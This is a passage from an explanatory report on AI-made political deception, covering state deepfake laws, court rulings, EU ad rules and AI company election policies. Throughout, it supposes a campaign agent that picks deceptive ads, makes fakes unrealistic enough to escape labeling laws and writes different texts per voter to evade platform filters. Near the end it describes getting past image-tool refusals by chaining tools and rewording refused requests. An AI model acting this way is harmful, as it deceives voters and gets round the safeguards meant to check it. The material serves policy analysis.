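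US candidates can still sue for defamation, but they have to prove that the attacker knew a claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and few cases end before the vote. They can also threaten to sue, which costs little and may work on a cautious television station even if the case would fail in court. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reported in October that candidates were turning to lawyers over AI attack ads.

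States have more room to punish lies about when, where or how to vote, but courts are limiting some of those laws too. Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court exempted one conservative group from Minnesota's ban on voting misinformation, which still applies to everyone else.

### Who puts their name to an attack

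Bad publicity hurts a candidate only if voters connect the candidate with the ad. This is partly why a 2002 US law makes federal candidates say they approve their own television and radio ads. Its supporters hoped candidates would be embarrassed to be heard approving nasty attacks.

It isn't clear that the rule reduced attacks. Outside groups now run a much larger share of purely negative ads than candidates do, as the 2024 figures showed, but court decisions after the rule also let those groups raise and spend far more. The rule may even help some attackers. In experiments published in 2018, Minah Jung and Clayton Critcher found that the approval line made people think better of candidates who attacked an opponent's policies, apparently because it made the ads more credible.

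Attacks by unknown groups seem to cause less backlash than attacks by candidates. In a 2012 study, Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov showed people the same kind of attack from different sponsors, and found that an unknown group's ad helped its favored candidate more than the candidate's own ad did. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky reached a similar conclusion in 2015 and attributed it to many voters not connecting a candidate with a group's ad. Coppock and colleagues' larger experiment on presidential ads found no clear difference between sponsors, so the advantage may be small when voters already know the candidates well.

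Avoiding even part of the backlash could change which ad an agent selects. In the earlier table of Marsh's ads, Hale lost 12 votes and Marsh lost 9 for every 1,000 people who saw the insult, so Marsh's margin improved by 3. If an unknown group ran the ad and Marsh lost only 3 votes, his margin would improve by 9, more than the 8 he gained from his positive ad.

Naming a group's donors may reduce this advantage. In an earlier experiment, published in 2013, Dowling and Wichowsky told some participants which donors had paid for a group's attack, and these participants supported the target more than those who hadn't learned about the donors. But in a real campaign, voters would have to look up the names or see them in the news, and some US nonprofits that run political ads don't have to name most of their donors.

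US television stations can't refuse or edit a candidate's ad for being false, but they can reject an outside group's ad and may be liable for defamation if they run it. An agent might therefore do better to put a clear lie in the candidate's own ad than in an outside group's.

### Laws against deepfakes

Most US states now regulate deepfakes of candidates. Stefani Langehennig, who studies AI policy at the University of Denver, writes in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle to keep up* (2026) that 31 states had such laws by June, of which 28 required a label and three banned certain deepfakes even when labeled. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* lists a fourth ban, in Oregon.

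| State | Is a label enough? | Main limits | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | Yes | Doesn't cover candidates for federal office | $2,000 and two years in prison |
| Maryland | No | The deepfake must harm a voter or be meant to | $5,000 and five years in prison |
| Minnesota | No | Last 90 days; the sharer must know it is a deepfake and mean to affect the election or harm a candidate | Prison; a convicted candidate can lose the office |
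| Texas | No | Last 30 days; the maker must intend to deceive | $4,000 and one year in jail |

MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* describes the limits Minnesota places on deepfakes. Of the law's penalties, only loss of office would directly lower the score of an agent that maximizes its candidate's chance of winning, and only if the score covered what happened after election day.

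These laws leave out many of the deepfakes that campaigns ran. The synthetic videos of Talarico from March and June 2026 appeared long before the 30-day period that the Texas law covers. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that deepfakes would already have done much of their damage by the time the ban applied.

That may underestimate the law's effect. If the damage from a fake halves every two days, as in the earlier example, a fake that lowered its target's support by 2 points would have almost no effect 30 days later. A short ban could then prevent most of the lost votes while leaving campaigns unrestricted for the rest of the year. The ban would fail if impressions last longer or news coverage keeps repeating the fake.

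Laws that only require a label have a different weakness, because the label may do little to stop people from sharing misleading images. Langehennig describes two experiments with 7,579 Americans in which warning labels on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the posts, but labels that only identified an image as AI-made hardly changed people's willingness to share it. The New York University experiment suggested that a label can also reduce support for the attacker, which may be one reason that most of the known AI-made ads in 2026 had no label.

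Labeling rules also work poorly for scenes that nobody would mistake for real. *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* (Hermani, 2026) describes AI ads that included a fistfight between candidates. MultiState reports that most states' laws cover only images realistic enough to convince a reasonable person. If obvious fakes can still lower voters' opinions of their targets, an agent could learn to make its attacks unrealistic enough to fall outside these laws.

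### What the courts have allowed

Courts have blocked several of these laws, including two that California passed in 2024. One let anyone who received a deceptive election deepfake sue for damages. A U.S. district judge ruled against it in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a case brought by people who make political parodies. The other required social media companies to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. The same judge struck it down because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. With a 72-hour limit, Marsh's false ad in the earlier example would have come down on about the third day, sooner than any Australian ruling described above.

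Hawaii had made it a crime to recklessly spread deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or changing how people voted (Calvert, 2026, *Regulating Political Deepfakes*). In January 2026 another federal judge struck down the law, finding that it restricted political speech based on its content and who was speaking (The Washington Times, 2026).

MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that Montana's law required labels on negative ads with AI-made content but not on positive ones. Three candidates complained after a political committee sent out flyers with candidate photos altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. In September a federal judge found that protecting elections was a compelling aim but that the law was not narrow enough. The judge also treated it as a restriction on viewpoint, according to AI Challenge Watch's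 *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. A rule like Montana's would discourage fake attacks but not fake praise, and this difference also made it hard to defend in court.

The Montana ruling protects only the committee and its treasurer, so the state can still enforce the law against others. Minnesota's ban also remains in force, though Elon Musk's X is still challenging it. In February an appeals court refused to suspend the ban for a state legislator who had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Campaigns therefore can't be sure which state laws will survive, and some may decide that the risk of prosecution is low enough to ignore.

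No federal law specifically covers AI-made political ads, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Bills introduced in 2024 would have banned deceptive AI media about federal candidates and required labels on AI-made ads, but Congress didn't pass them. That September the Federal Election Commission decided not to write new rules, saying that its existing ban on candidates falsely claiming to speak for their opponents applies whatever technology they use. That ban leaves out many of the deepfakes described here.

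*Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) argues that laws against a particular technology fail because a dishonest campaign can tell the same lie with another tool. Experiments support this argument. In Dan's study, crude edits hurt a politician as much as AI-made videos did. An agent that could choose among formats would switch as soon as the law penalized the one it was using. But a US law against the lie itself would face the same constitutional objections as Ohio's did.

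Other countries have gone further. South Korea bans campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before an election, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. Its election commission found 129 violations in the first three weeks after the ban took effect in January 2024. This suggests that the threat of prison didn't stop everyone, though nobody knows how many fakes there would have been without it. Brazil's electoral court banned campaign deepfakes in 2024, and a candidate who uses one can lose the right to run or, if elected, lose office.

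### Europe's advertising rules

The European Union has focused on making political ads easier to trace. Its regulation, which came fully into force in October 2025, requires a political ad to carry a label, name its sponsor and disclose whether the sponsor used personal data to target it. Advertisers can target people only with data that those people provided themselves. Ng points out that the regulation doesn't ban false claims.

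It could still reduce the votes a campaign gains by lying. Marsh can send a false claim about Hale to 3,000 chosen voters and hope that her campaign never sees it. If the ad has to carry his name and he can't easily choose who receives it, more people are likely to notice and correct the claim. In the earlier formula, this raises *q*, the share of voters who learn about the deception in time.

Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, saying the rules were too difficult to follow. A campaign agent there can therefore no longer use two of the largest systems for placing paid ads and measuring responses. It can still publish ordinary posts, but those reach people largely through likes, comments and shares. The withdrawal could push agents toward seeking attention, the measure on which the insult had its clearest lead among Marsh's ads, though nobody has yet shown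 that this happened.

### What AI companies forbid

AI companies can act faster than courts, and the First Amendment doesn't limit them. Their policies on campaigning differ a good deal.

| Company | Policy dated | Campaigning | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Banned, along with efforts to demobilize voters | Banned |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | Mostly allowed, but not targeting voters | Banned |
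| Google | December 2024 | No general ban | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes |

OpenAI's policy prohibits running a campaign agent on its models. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban but relaxed it to allow ordinary political discussion and research. Its policy would still forbid an agent from choosing which voters get which message.

A company can enforce such rules by training its models to refuse, by checking how people use them, or by closing accounts. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended a developer that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, for a group that supported him. Losing an account during a campaign would immediately reduce the votes an agent could win, unlike a fine after election day. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates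 in the month before the 2024 election.

Requests for text are harder to police. A prompt for a short message about bus fares may come from a candidate, a newspaper or a student, and the company can't tell whether the message is one of 200 drafts in an automated test. A company can sometimes recognize election work, as the blocked training job in El and Zou's study showed, but OpenAI accepted other training on political persuasion.

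In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported that leading AI image tools produced election disinformation in 41% of tests. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests by the Brennan Center between February and October 2026. Six chatbots consistently refused to endorse false election claims in text, but every tool the researchers asked for fake images, video or audio produced something convincing, such as a picture of someone stuffing a drop box with ballots.

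When the researchers repeated their image tests in October, Google's Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta's AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. OpenAI had tightened its rules, and ChatGPT now answered such requests with cartoons. The researchers asked mostly for fake evidence of election fraud, so the results don't show how often these tools would help a candidate misrepresent an opponent. Limits on depicting politicians seem to have loosened, at least for video. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that AI video tools had stopped prohibiting depictions of public figures.

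An agent could also get around a tool's restrictions by combining it with another. When the researchers asked Runway, a video and image generator, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. They then gave the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back. An agent could also keep rewording a request, where a human might give up after three refusals. If a tool refuses 90% of the time and each new wording has an independent chance of success, an agent that tries 20 wordings will succeed at least once 88% of the time.

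AI companies catch some misuse. Ahmed reports that OpenAI stopped an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to help place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of invented reporters. But real news outlets had already published some of the stories.

None of these controls work on open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The developers can write rules into a license, but they can't see what a campaign asks the model to do or cut off the campaign's access. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. A company that tightens its policy may lose its least honest customers to these models without preventing many lies.

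A campaign that runs its own model still needs a company to deliver its messages, and regulators can make that company pay too, as they did after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. Phone companies and social media platforms can block a message whichever model wrote it, but they have to notice it first. If an agent writes a slightly different text for every voter, they have no single message to look for.
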